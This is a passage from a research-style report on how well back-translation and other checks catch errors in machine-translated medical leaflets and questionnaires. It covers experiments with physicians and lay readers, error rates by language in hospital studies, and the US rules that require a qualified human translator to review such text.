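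An LLM judge can also overlook a distinction that it is able to make. The judge in Oksanen's experiment treated "must" and "should" as equivalent even when both texts were in English. A more fluent judge would therefore not necessarily help, but a prompt that lists the differences that matter might.

Rules for checking numbers need almost no knowledge of the language. But Oksanen's program does not convert units, so it would flag correct conversions as errors, such as 8.5 daNm for 85 Nm or any temperature changed from Fahrenheit to Celsius. For medical text, where translators may convert temperatures and weights for the reader, someone would have to add those conversions to the program.

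### Whether combining checks helps

Suppose a checker flags a translation whenever either of two checks does. If their mistakes are independent, with detection rates *d₁* and *d₂*, the combined rate is

d = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

False alarm rates combine in the same way. Two checks that each catch 70 percent of errors would together catch 91 percent, but if each had a false alarm rate of 15 percent, their combined rate would be 28 percent.

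Different checks often miss the same errors. In the Pali study, an expert could read the fifth ranked riskiest by back-translation and the fifth ranked riskiest by the score based on unusual Pali and disagreement between the translating models. If the two checks missed errors independently, the expert would find about 90 percent of the major errors. Given their actual overlap, the expert would find an estimated 76 percent. Merging the two into a single score raised the AUC only from 0.820 to 0.832.

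Merging a good ranking with a poor one can make the good one worse. When Metzger combined the strong judges' score with the cheaper score, the AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.935, and adding back-translation lowered it further, to 0.920. Using the cheaper score as a separate alarm would not have helped much either, since at a budget of 20 percent its unusual-Pali component found only two major errors that the judges had missed.

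Running the same model several times helps mainly when its answers are unstable. When Chopra and colleagues took the majority verdict of three runs, GPT-4o's correlation on the 2021 data rose from 0.41 to 0.42, while GPT-OSS-20B's on the synthetic errors rose from 0.66 to 0.82. Voting can remove random slips but not a consistent misunderstanding, because every run has the same gaps in knowledge.

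Oksanen's combination worked better because the two checks had different weaknesses. The trained checker was good at detecting changes of wording and poor at detecting changes of units, and the number program was the reverse. Together they raised detection from 90 to 97 percent, while alerts on unaltered passages rose only from 3.4 to 4.0 percent. However, false alarms on harmless changes of number format rose from 13 to 39 percent. Most of those came from thousands separators and alternative spellings of units, and a programmer can change the rules to accept these.

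A back-translation could similarly add to a direct judge if it revealed errors that the judge missed. None of these experiments shows whether it does, because the Pali study measured the back-translation with chrF and AskQE did not combine its score with xCOMET or MetricX. Metzger suggests using the cheap scores to select passages for the strong judges, then using the judges to select passages for a human, but did not test the whole sequence. The judges would not see any errors that the cheap scores passed, and at a budget of 20 percent the best cheap score passed about 40 percent of the major errors in the full collection.

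## What people decide when they are shown a back-translation

Metzger's method sends the riskiest passages to an expert who can read Pali, but a doctor with a Chinese leaflet often has no one nearby who can read Chinese. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) describes people in this position, who cannot edit the output because they do not know the target language but still have to decide whether to share it. Three experiments have tested whether a back-translation helps them, and the results differ.

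### The physician experiment

Mehandru and colleagues recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from six real emergency department discharge notes, with Google Translate's Chinese version of each. The researchers chose sentences that were complex or contained words with several meanings, so errors were much more common than in everyday notes. Three bilingual physicians judged whether the Chinese conveyed the meaning and how much harm it could do. They found 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate. Nine carried at least a moderate clinical risk, and one of those risks was life-threatening.

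Each physician first judged all 28 sentences seeing only the English and the Chinese, then judged them again with one kind of help. Thirty-five physicians saw Google Translate's translation of the Chinese back into English. The other 30 saw a label based on a score from COMET-QE, the quality estimation model. The possible labels were that the meaning was consistent with the source, that the translation kept most of the meaning, or that it kept only some of it.

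Each time, the physicians decided whether to hand over the Chinese translation and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The instructions asked them to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the note with the patient, and to ignore the possibility of lawsuits.

The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA), which rewards people for being sure when they are right and penalizes them for being sure when they are wrong. With *S* sentences and a confidence rating *c* for each,

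CWA = (1/S) × Σ (± c/5)

where the sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. A right decision made with a confidence of 5 earns 1 point, and with a confidence of 1 it earns 0.2. A wrong decision loses the same amount. The paper multiplies the average by 100, so scores run from −100 to 100. A physician who approved all 28 translations with full confidence would have scored 7.

| Group | Without help | With help |
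|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation label | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Back-translation | 7.9 | 8.6 |

The label raised the score significantly (p = 0.03), but the back-translation did not (p = 0.7). By this measure, physicians who read the back-translations did only slightly better than someone who approves every translation.

### The dangerous sentences

The results look very different for translations that could hurt someone. The table shows the share of physicians in each group who made the right decision on seven of the sentences.

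| Sentence | Clinical risk | Back-translation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis, with three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| You fainted because of a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Norco (an opioid) causes drowsiness, so do not drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
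| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

On the six riskiest of these sentences, the back-translation group was right 87 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 percent for the label group.

The labels explain much of the gap. Only two translations in the set carried a high risk, the knee and antibiotics sentences, and COMET-QE rated both as keeping most of the meaning. That label may have described the sentences fairly as a whole, but a physician couldn't tell from it whether the missing part was a filler word or the name of a drug. COMET-QE also rated two of the nine risky translations as fully consistent with the source. The epilepsy sentence got the lowest label, and most of the label group rejected the translation.

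The exception is the warning about painkillers, which matters to patients with bleeding or kidney problems. Only 31 percent of the back-translation group judged it correctly. The paper does not give the back-translation of this sentence, so it is unclear whether most of the group approved a faulty Chinese warning, probably because the back-translation looked harmless, or withheld a correct one, probably because the back-translation looked wrong.

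The bilingual physicians rated 15 translations as adequate but rated the risk as clinically insignificant for only 11, so at least four adequate translations carried some risk.

### Better judgment or more rejections

A physician can catch more bad translations by getting better at recognizing them or by rejecting more translations overall. One who rejected 80 percent of translations at random would catch 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also reject 80 percent of the good ones.

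Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory. Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, as before, and let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area below it. Then

discrimination = z(d) − z(f)

Someone who rejects translations at random scores 0, however often they reject. A cautious physician who rejects 80 percent of bad translations and 50 percent of good ones scores 0.84, and so does a more trusting physician who rejects 50 percent of bad translations and 20 percent of good ones. The two are equally good at telling good translations from bad ones and differ only in how readily they reject.

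Mehandru and colleagues scored adequate and inadequate translations separately. The back-translation group had the higher CWA on inadequate translations, and the label group had it on adequate ones. This pattern would be expected if reading the back-translation made physicians more likely to reject a translation.

The overall scores also suggest that for each extra bad translation the physicians caught with a back-translation, they rejected about one more good one. If their average confidence was 3 whether they were right or wrong, the scores of 7.9 without help and 8.6 with a back-translation both correspond to about 16 right decisions out of 28. If they also rejected 80 percent of the 13 inadequate translations, they would have approved only about 6 of the 15 adequate ones.

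In the hypothetical batch of 1,000 sentences with 20 critical errors, physicians with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 60 percent would accept 396 sentences, 4 of them wrong. The risk of error in an accepted sentence would fall from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 100, but the physicians would send 604 sentences to an interpreter, 588 of them correctly translated. Telling physicians to distrust the software could reduce a hospital's use of bad translations in much the same way.

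Even so, the table shows that the share of the back-translation group that judged correctly falls with each step down in clinical risk, from 97 percent for the life-threatening sentence to 31 percent for the mild one. The back-translation apparently helped physicians recognize the most serious errors, but its awkward English also put them off translations that were good enough.

In one example from the survey, the original sentence told a patient that they had been in the hospital because they lost consciousness after getting an IV placed. It came back as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." Chinese verbs have no tense, and the Chinese sentence marks the fainting as a completed event, so the back-translation introduced the present-tense error. "Vein injection" is closer to what the Chinese reader sees, which is the ordinary term for an intravenous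 injection. COMET-QE rated this translation as consistent with the source. A physician who rejected it because it seemed to describe repeated fainting would have been reacting to the back-translator's error.

After the experiment, the physicians rated from 1 to 5 how confident they would be using the tools in their clinical work. The back-translation group gave Google Translate an average of 1.6, and the label group gave the quality estimation system an average of 2.6. When asked what they would like instead, the physicians most wanted to be told plainly whether the translation was correct, where any errors were, and what medical type they were.

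### Spanish leaflets and four kinds of help

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, give enough detail to measure both how well people tell good translations from bad ones and how readily they reject a translation. To test questions from AskQE, which they had developed earlier, they recruited 73 English speakers in the United States with little or no Spanish and analyzed the answers of 72. The participants imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance and decided whether a Spanish translation was safe to share with a neighbor or needed a bilingual reviewer first.

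Each participant judged 20 translations, rating each one first without help and then with one of four kinds of help. One group saw error highlights that xCOMET had added to the Spanish text. A second read a short explanation of the translation's quality by Llama 3 70B. A third saw Google Translate's back-translation. The fourth saw a table of AskQE questions that put the answers from the original next to those from the back-translation and marked any differences in color.

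Ten of the translations were safe to share. Five were unaltered, and five had a harmless change, such as a synonym or a misspelling. The other ten were unsafe, nearly all because of a planted critical error such as an altered meaning or an omission. Five bilingual annotators had judged 40 translations, and Ki and colleagues kept 20 on which the annotators largely agreed. The test therefore leaves out many of the borderline cases that a real user would face.

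In this study, over-reliance means changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the help. The rejection rates below pool the paper's decision counts across the 18 people in each group, and differ from its published averages by one or two percentage points.

| Help | Bad translations rejected, before and after | Good translations rejected, before and after | Final accuracy | Over-reliance |
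|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 47%, 54% | 27%, 25% | 0.647 | 10.0% |
| LLM explanation | 53%, 68% | 27%, 31% | 0.693 | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 51%, 62% | 31%, 19% | 0.716 | 7.2% |
| Question table | 54%, 69% | 22%, 15% | 0.765 | 7.8% |

Every kind of help except error highlights improved accuracy significantly. The question-table group had the highest final accuracy, but it was also the most accurate before getting help (0.659, compared with 0.603 for the back-translation group). Both groups gained about 11 points, and their final accuracies did not differ significantly.

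The back-translation group rejected 146 of its 360 translations before seeing the returned English and 146 afterward, but the second time it rejected 21 more of the bad translations and 21 fewer of the good ones. Its discrimination between good and bad translations rose from 0.52 to 1.19, a gain of 0.67, and the question table produced the same gain. In the group shown LLM explanations, rejections rose from 144 to 179, but discrimination rose only from 0.68 to 0.97.

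Explanations also led to the most over-reliance, with 48 cases. In 31 of them, a participant had rightly decided to share a translation but changed their mind after reading the explanation, presumably because the model had found fault with the Spanish. Back-translations led to over-reliance in 26 decisions, but a larger share of these were dangerous. In 16 of them, the participant had planned to hold back a bad translation and then decided to share it.

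In every group except the one with LLM explanations, people recognized good translations significantly more often than bad ones. Without help, participants correctly judged 73 percent of the good translations and 51 percent of the bad ones, and they were about as confident when they misjudged a bad translation as when they judged one correctly. With a back-translation, participants correctly judged 81 percent of the good translations and 62 percent of the bad ones, so they would still have shared 38 percent of the bad translations with the neighbor.

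At these rates, the risk of an error per sentence in the batch of 1,000 would fall to about 1 in 70 without a back-translation and about 1 in 105 with one. The user would send about 200 sentences to a bilingual reviewer, who would find an error in 1 in 16 of them.

The 38 percent can be compared with the AskQE test, where back-translation hid 10 to 13 percent of similar planted errors, by GPT-4's estimate. If the same holds here, the participants missed about twice as many errors while reading as the back-translation hid, although ten sentences are too few to be sure. A participant who had the question table commented on "small but seriously important words I missed".

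Participants judged poorly how much the help had benefited them. They gave explanations, back-translations and question tables the same average helpfulness rating, 4.39 on a scale of 1 to 5.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Back-translation helped the English speakers tell good translations from bad ones, but it seems mostly to have made the physicians reject more translations. The materials probably explain much of the difference. The English speakers' good translations were Spanish versions by professional translators, half of them with a trivial change such as a synonym or a misspelling. Google Translate turns such Spanish into clean English, usually with no trace of the change. The physicians' adequate translations were Google Translate's own Chinese versions of sentences that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, and some came back in broken English.

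Spanish is also easier for an English speaker to guess at. Even participants who barely know it can recognize words such as "hospital" and notice when a number or a name has changed. Google Translate was also translating somebody else's text back in the Spanish experiment, whereas in the physician experiment it was translating its own. The physicians could therefore have missed some of its mistakes because it turned a wrongly translated word back into the original one.

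Translation software has improved since 2023, so a physician today would probably see less broken English and reject fewer good translations. It is harder to predict how many bad ones they would still reject. The physicians probably rejected some translations because the back-translation was clumsy, when the translation also happened to contain an error. A better back-translator would remove that clumsiness, and if it repaired errors as Oksanen's trained model did, it would also hide some real errors.

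### Confidence without better translations

The third experiment, by Zouhar and colleagues (2021), measured the quality of the messages that people sent. Participants wrote in English for translation into Czech or Estonian, languages they did not know. According to Mehandru and colleagues, the task was to book a hotel room. The tool could show a back-translation, paraphrases of the English or a quality estimate, and participants could reword their messages in response.

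Writers who reworded their messages with the help of a back-translation became more confident in the result, but the quality of the Czech and Estonian did not improve. The added confidence would be harmless if the writers had started out too pessimistic about good translations. The quality may not have improved because a writer who rewords until the English comes back intact is choosing wording the system can reverse, which isn't necessarily what a Czech hotel clerk would find clearest.

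The confidence results conflict, since the physicians ended up with little confidence in Google Translate. In both cases, people may have been responding to how the returned English looked. A short message about a hotel room tends to come back looking fine, while a sentence about a clonazepam bridge comes back mangled. How the English looks is an unreliable guide to the translation's accuracy, because back-translation can hide errors or raise false alarms about a correct translation.

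### Fluent English with the wrong meaning

Modern systems rarely produce gibberish, so the most relevant question is how people respond to fluent text that is wrong. Two recent studies tested how people read a fluent translation with its source next to it. Neither included a back-translation, but a person checking a round trip does something similar with two English texts.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, set up a game for 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. A fictional Spanish speaker had lost something in the museum and described where she had been. Visitors saw each Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation and chose which of two pictures matched the message. In one message she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, so the correct picture showed a decorated floor. The English translation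 read "Write letters and signs of many languages", and the wrong picture showed sticky notes on which people had written words.

Only visitors who knew Spanish well recognized every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English, but not a fluent translation with the wrong meaning. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice even the clumsy English, although English speakers had spotted it when the researchers tested the sentences beforehand. When the wrong meaning pointed to the wrong picture, visitors with some or no Spanish chose the right one less often.

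Many of these visitors did not believe the translation was right but relied on it because they had no way to assess it and no other information. Back-translation may appeal to people in the same position because it gives them something to do. Xiao and colleagues also told visitors after each message whether they had picked the right picture, and those misled by an error became warier of using the tool again. A doctor who hands over a mistranslated leaflet may never find out, and so may not have that reason to become more careful.

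Most of the museum visitors could not read the source well, which is the problem a round trip is supposed to solve. But being able to read the source may not be enough either. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 participants source texts side by side with translations. Some were easy-to-read translations from a language model, and others were the same output revised by the researchers to keep more of the original content. Half of the comparison used simple stories, and the other half used difficult literary and philosophical prose.

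Participants rated the more faithful translations higher for the simple stories. For the difficult prose, their ratings did not reliably differ, although the more faithful translations again kept more of the source. Mao and colleagues conclude that people can be unable to evaluate a translation even when they have the source in front of them.

Their participants rated only overall quality and were not asked to look for missing content, so a careful reviewer would probably do better. A doctor glancing at two versions of a long instruction at the end of a shift is closer to the participants' situation. Short sentences and specific questions, such as which drug, what dose and when to stop, should make the comparison easier. Ki and colleagues' question tables use specific questions, but they did not improve discrimination any more than plain back-translations did.

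## Back-translation in medical and questionnaire translation

The number of dangerous errors a doctor has to find in a translated leaflet depends heavily on the patient's language. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) divided 34 sets of real instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated every section into the hospital's four most common languages after English. Other professional translators then compared each version with the English, without knowing its source, and graded the harm its errors could do. An error was clinically impactful if it could hurt the patient or impair or delay care.

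| Language | Sections with such an error, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, AI | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |

The professionals also made such errors, in one Chinese section out of five. The software matched them only in Spanish, where the gap between 24 and 12 percent is a difference of eight instructions against four and may be due to chance. The figures don't cover chatbots, because the hospital had chosen a dedicated translation system over a large language model, partly because its staff feared that a language model would invent things.

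One translated section omitted the advice to take rescue and controller medicines. In another, an instruction for parents to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach, before each feeding referred to a "test tube" instead. "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "Changes in poetry". A faithful back-translator would reproduce all three errors, and any doctor would notice the word "poetry". The "test tube" error is less certain to show up, because a back-translator who sees "before each feeding" might reasonably write "feeding tube".

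Chatbots scored somewhat higher than Google Translate in the 2026 hospital study *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. Professional medical translators scored translations of four short instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. On a scale of 1 to 5, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79, Microsoft Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The clearest difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. The paper reports five potentially harmful errors for Copilot and Google Translate and none for ChatGPT-4.

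None of the harmful errors was in Vietnamese, which looks much better than the Seattle result. But one translator per language judged four texts of about 100 words, so the Seattle figures deserve more weight. The tools tested were the September 2024 versions, and current ones are probably better.

The translators counted mistranslated and unexplained abbreviations among the errors that made a text harmful. A round trip is badly suited to catching unexplained abbreviations, because the doctor who wrote them knows what they mean when they come back.

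The accuracy of machine translation varies by language. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, summarize a 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues in which 8 percent of the Spanish translations and 19 percent of the Chinese ones were inaccurate. The potential for harm was present in 2 percent of the Spanish translations and 8 percent of the Chinese ones. Taira, Kreger and colleagues tested 20 common instructions in seven languages. Native speakers who did not work in health care read the translations and explained in English what each one meant. The translations kept the meaning in 94 percent of cases in Spanish, 90 percent in Tagalog, 82.5 percent in Korean, 82 percent in Chinese, 77.5 percent in Vietnamese, 67.5 percent in Farsi and 55 percent in Armenian.

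In one Armenian translation, the ibuprofen recommended for pain became an "anti-tank missile." In a Chinese one, Coumadin, a blood thinner, became soybean, so the text said that patients' soybean level was too high and that they should take no more soybean. The volunteers' explanations were a kind of back-translation, and they worked well on errors as gross as these. But comparing English texts would not have revealed one problem in Farsi. Farsi is written from right to left, but the software's output appeared on the worksheet from left to right, so the first volunteer couldn't read it at all. A back-translator working from the characters on a screen might still return perfect English, even though no patient could use the worksheet.

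### When the return trip is as weak as the outward one

Even if a check worked equally well in every language, it would leave patients with very different risks. Suppose that readers of a back-translation reject 62 percent of bad translations and 19 percent of good ones, as the English speakers with Spanish leaflets did. Put into the formula from the start of the report, with the Seattle error rates, these figures give:

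| Language | Sections wrong before the check | Passed sections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 24% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 34% |
| Somali | 92% | 84% |

Readers would have to reject 99.5 percent of the bad Somali sections to bring the risk down to the 7 percent that Spanish patients face with no check. The table is only a rough guide, because the rates come from single short texts and the Seattle sections are longer, but it does show that a hospital can't make up for poor translation with an ordinary check.

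The check is also unlikely to work equally well. A system that translates badly into Somali has probably seen little Somali, and so may read it badly too. One result is more false alarms, and the other is more repair. In the earlier example, the foreign wording was 99 times likelier for "should" than for "must", and the back-translator returned "should" although 95 percent of such sentences in English manuals have "must". A back-translator with a poorer grasp of the language might treat the same wording as only three times likelier for "should". The probability of "must" is then

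0.95 / (0.95 + 3 × 0.05) = 0.95 / 1.10 ≈ 0.86

so "must" comes back and the error disappears. The less a system understands of the foreign text, the more it has to rely on what English documents usually contain.

However, a weak system also makes cruder errors in the forward translation, which are easy to see. The software's Somali averaged 2.08 out of 5 for fluency, and much of it might come back as nonsense that no doctor would give to a patient. The check might therefore lead to the right decision nearly every time for Somali, but a rule against using the software for Somali would do the same. The worrying cases are languages that the software translates moderately well, such as Vietnamese in the Seattle study, where the output is good enough to return as plausible English but is wrong in two sections out of five.

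There is little direct evidence on how the share of errors that back-translation hides varies by language. In *AskQE*, the share of planted errors still visible after back-translation was not far below average for any language, and Burkert and colleagues' scores for each language combine both translation directions. Nobody seems to have planted errors in Somali or Armenian medical text and counted how many a back-translation reveals.

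### Scoring the English that comes back

Researchers also use back-translation to measure translation quality, which lets one English-speaking team grade translations into many languages. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) used it to assess spoken translation in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*. They took 14 passages, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of doctors talking to patients and left in every "um" and "ah". An investigator read each passage into the Google Translate app, which spoke the translation in six languages. Trained medical interpreters translated the original recordings into the same languages.

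Professional translators who had not seen the original English then translated all the recordings back into English. Two researchers compared these translations with the original and marked each passage as correct, partially wrong or totally wrong. A clinician with 25 years of experience then judged whether the differences mattered medically, without knowing which language had been used or whether the app or an interpreter had produced the passage.

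| Language | Clinically wrong passages, app (of 14) | Clinically wrong passages, interpreter (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All | 28 (33%) | 4 (5%) |

With 14 passages per language, the error rate for each language is very uncertain. Two errors in 14 are compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 43 percent. The overall gap between the app and the interpreters is too large to be explained by chance. The app's error rate was also higher in the four less common languages (43 percent) than in Spanish and Vietnamese (14 percent).

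The interpreters also serve as a control for the back-translation step. All 14 of the interpreter's Arabic passages were back-translated without any wording errors, so back-translation from Arabic adds few errors to a good translation. The app's five bad Arabic passages were therefore probably bad before they were translated back. The same reasoning applies to Spanish.

In Amharic, the researchers marked nine of the interpreter's passages as wrong in wording, against six of the app's. Feinberg and colleagues list the back-translation among the possible causes, along with the interpreter's ability and the reviewers' judgment. For clinical errors, they report a chi-squared value of 24.00 on McNemar's test for paired data, the highest that 28 errors by the app against 4 by interpreters can produce. That value is possible only if the app also made a clinical error in every passage that an interpreter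 got clinically wrong, in the same language. (The abstract gives 45.07, which these counts cannot produce.) Perhaps those passages were hard to translate, or perhaps something in the back-translation made both versions look wrong. Someone who knows Amharic could find out by listening to the recordings.

Some of the study's examples raise the same doubt. A passage about a cyst behind the knee came back with "swelling" instead of "cyst", and the researchers marked it as partially wrong. If the foreign word covers both, as it may well, the translation was fine and the back-translator chose the less exact English word. The clinician accepted this one, but scoring the English text attributes every such loss to the outward translation.

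The study has no control for hidden errors. If the back-translators repaired any, the true error rates are higher than 33 and 5 percent, and the app's rate is probably underestimated by more because it made more errors. The back-translators could presumably also hear which recordings had a synthetic voice, and this may have made them more literal or more suspicious.

The counts of wording errors are less reliable than the counts of clinical errors for two reasons. After a joint test on 20 passages, each researcher scored only the app or only the interpreters, so stricter scoring by one researcher would make that side's translations look worse. The published counts also seem inconsistent, because the app has eight clinically wrong passages in Burmese but only four with wrong wording. The clinician reviewed only passages that the researchers had already marked as wrong, so the wording count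 must leave out some of those passages.

Martos and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having translators read the Somali itself. This requires two qualified graders for each language and a different set of translators for the professional versions. The extra cost seems worthwhile for measuring how bad a translation is, at least for a sample large enough to show how much the English scores miss.

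### What questionnaire guidelines ask for

Researchers who translate questionnaires have the most experience with human back-translation and have debated it the longest. Brislin's back-translation procedure is now one of several steps in the usual guidelines for health questionnaires, which call for independent forward translations, a synthesis of them, a back-translation, a review by an expert committee and a trial with respondents.

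*Validity evidence of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* describes a thorough process for producing the Brazilian version of a standard American survey of hospital patients. Two Brazilian translators, one a specialist and one with no knowledge of the subject, worked separately, and the researcher merged their versions with their help. Two native English speakers unfamiliar with the subject then translated the merged version back into English. An 11-member committee of translators, patient safety specialists and a language professor reviewed the result before a trial and a final check by the survey's original authors.

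Few translation projects complete every step. *A COSMIN-based systematic review of the measurement properties of cross-cultural versions* (2026) examined five translated versions of a questionnaire about obsessive healthy eating. It found that four had an adequate back-translation, but only two had an expert committee and two a trial. Only the Turkish version went through every step. Researchers with limited budgets seem to keep the back-translation and drop the committee, but the best experiment on the subject suggests they should do the opposite.

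In *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015) made four French versions of an English questionnaire, using back-translation, an expert committee, both or neither. Fifteen bilingual people compared them with the original and ranked the committee versions highest. The errors addressed were in style, intensity, time frame, breadth and meaning. Most of these are matters of degree, which a back-translator can easily erase by choosing the nearest ordinary English word.

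The researchers also gave the four versions at random to 4,074 people with rheumatoid arthritis, kidney failure or diabetes, and all performed about equally well as measuring instruments. Epstein and colleagues conclude that back-translation has a moderate impact, while a committee helps to make the content accurate. A Swedish team adapting a questionnaire about stigma similarly reports in *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire* that the committee found the problems of meaning, which the back-translation did not reveal.

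### What back-translation found in a European survey

*Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) examined back-translation using records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. Additional people repeated the official comparison of the English original with the back-translations, and they didn't consistently find the same problems. Native speakers also checked the translations directly, which showed that the back-translations had exposed some problems, raised quite a number of false alarms and left many problems hidden.

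Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give one example of each outcome.

| English original | What came back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "campaigning", as a charity's activity | "election campaigning" | Caught: the German had "Wahlkampf", an election campaign |
| "downhearted and depressed" | "low and depressed" | Hidden: the German had "depressiv", which suggests the illness more than a bad mood |
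| "a club, society or an association" | "an association, a collective or a federation" | False alarm |

The English "depressed" covers both the mood and the illness, so a back-translator can correctly use it for a word that means only the illness. The back-translation then hides an error that matters in a health survey, because someone who feels miserable but isn't ill might answer "never".

The main alternative to back-translation is team translation. In TRAPD, a version developed for the European Social Survey, two or more translators draft the translation, a team reviews the drafts, someone makes the final decisions, and the team tests the result and documents the process. Behr and Hanke think its most important feature is that people judge the translation in the target language. The University of Michigan's Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines now recommend a team approach and present back-translation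 as past advice.

In 2019, Behr and Hanke had planned a study comparing team review with back-translation but had no data yet. Behr and Michael Braun published the study in 2023, and it is listed on *Dr. Dorothée Behr*, her page at GESIS, the German research institute where she works. Both methods started from the same first German translations of international survey questions, which contained 29 known problems. None of these problems remained after team review, while 22 remained after back-translation, comparison and correction.

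A human round trip, in which a person compared the texts and a translator made corrections, therefore removed about a quarter of the problems, far less than the 87 percent of planted errors that survived the return trip in Oksanen's manuals. Wrong numbers and missing negations are easier to see in English than the awkward or slightly wrong wordings that make up much of a questionnaire's problems. A doctor's risk lies somewhere between the two, since the difference between "hold" and "keep" is as subtle as the wording problems in a survey.

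Behr and Braun also put 15 of the questions to respondents in both German versions. Answers differed significantly on five, and only one of those differences clearly came from an error that remained after back-translation. This result and Epstein's are reassuring for survey researchers, who work with averages, but not for a patient who acts on one sentence of a consent form or leaflet.

### The defenders' reply

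Defenders of back-translation mostly answer that critics test a simplified version of the method. In *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires*, Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues (2017) describe the process used by the EORTC, a European cancer research organization that maintains questionnaires for patients. Back-translation comes after the forward translations have been merged, and there is one round of review before a trial with patients and another after it. They report a general consensus among the main organizations in the field that reviewing the back-translation is an important step, and they offer a framework for doing it well. Tyupa (2011) attempted a similar framework on theoretical grounds in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*.

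This criticism is partly fair. Behr and Hanke themselves call the method problematic especially when it is the only check. Back-translation also lets questionnaire developers, who may be responsible for 40 language versions but read only three, ask questions about the rest. For example, a translation committee may not know that the developer meant "downhearted" to exclude clinical depression. If the back-translator produces a literal record with notes instead of a polished English text, the developer can raise the point.

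Consensus is weaker evidence than experiment, though, and in 2005 McKenna and Doward, quoted by Behr and Hanke, objected to presenting an untested method as good practice. Tests since then have found that back-translation makes a modest contribution at best when a good team is also working on the translation. Dept argues in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that a literal translation can look excellent when back-translated and still measure something different from the original. Dept co-founded a firm that sells more elaborate translation designs, but Brislin made much the same point about English grammar in 1970.

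The defence of back-translation also assumes weeks of work, several bilingual people and an author who takes part in the discussion, none of which a hospital ward has. A doctor with a discharge leaflet has only the back-translation, which its defenders say should never be used alone.

### The rules on human review

In the United States, about 28.5 million people aged five and older had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act protects them by banning discrimination in health care. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current regulations in 2024, and they apply to nearly every organization in the health care system, according to the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group.

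*Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a federal regulation published online in the eCFR, requires a "qualified human translator" to review a hospital's machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions with drug doses clearly meet the second condition and usually the third.

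A doctor who reads only the back-translated English does not satisfy this rule, however carefully they compare it with the original, because a translator must review the translation itself. Back-translation then adds little, except perhaps to show the translator which passages to read most carefully. The regulation does not provide for reviewing only the passages that software has flagged, so Oksanen's division of labour could guide a translator's attention but not replace the full reading.

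Voice apps and machine translation fall under different paragraphs of the Section 1557 regulation. HHS's December 2024 letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, defines machine translation as text-based, as Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports. When a patient needs spoken interpretation, the regulation requires the hospital to offer a qualified interpreter. In an emergency, an unqualified adult may interpret for a short time until one arrives. The paragraph on machine translation has no such exception.

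The review requirement was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. By then a federal court had struck down part of the 2024 rule, but IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) explains that the decision concerned gender identity and left the other provisions in force.

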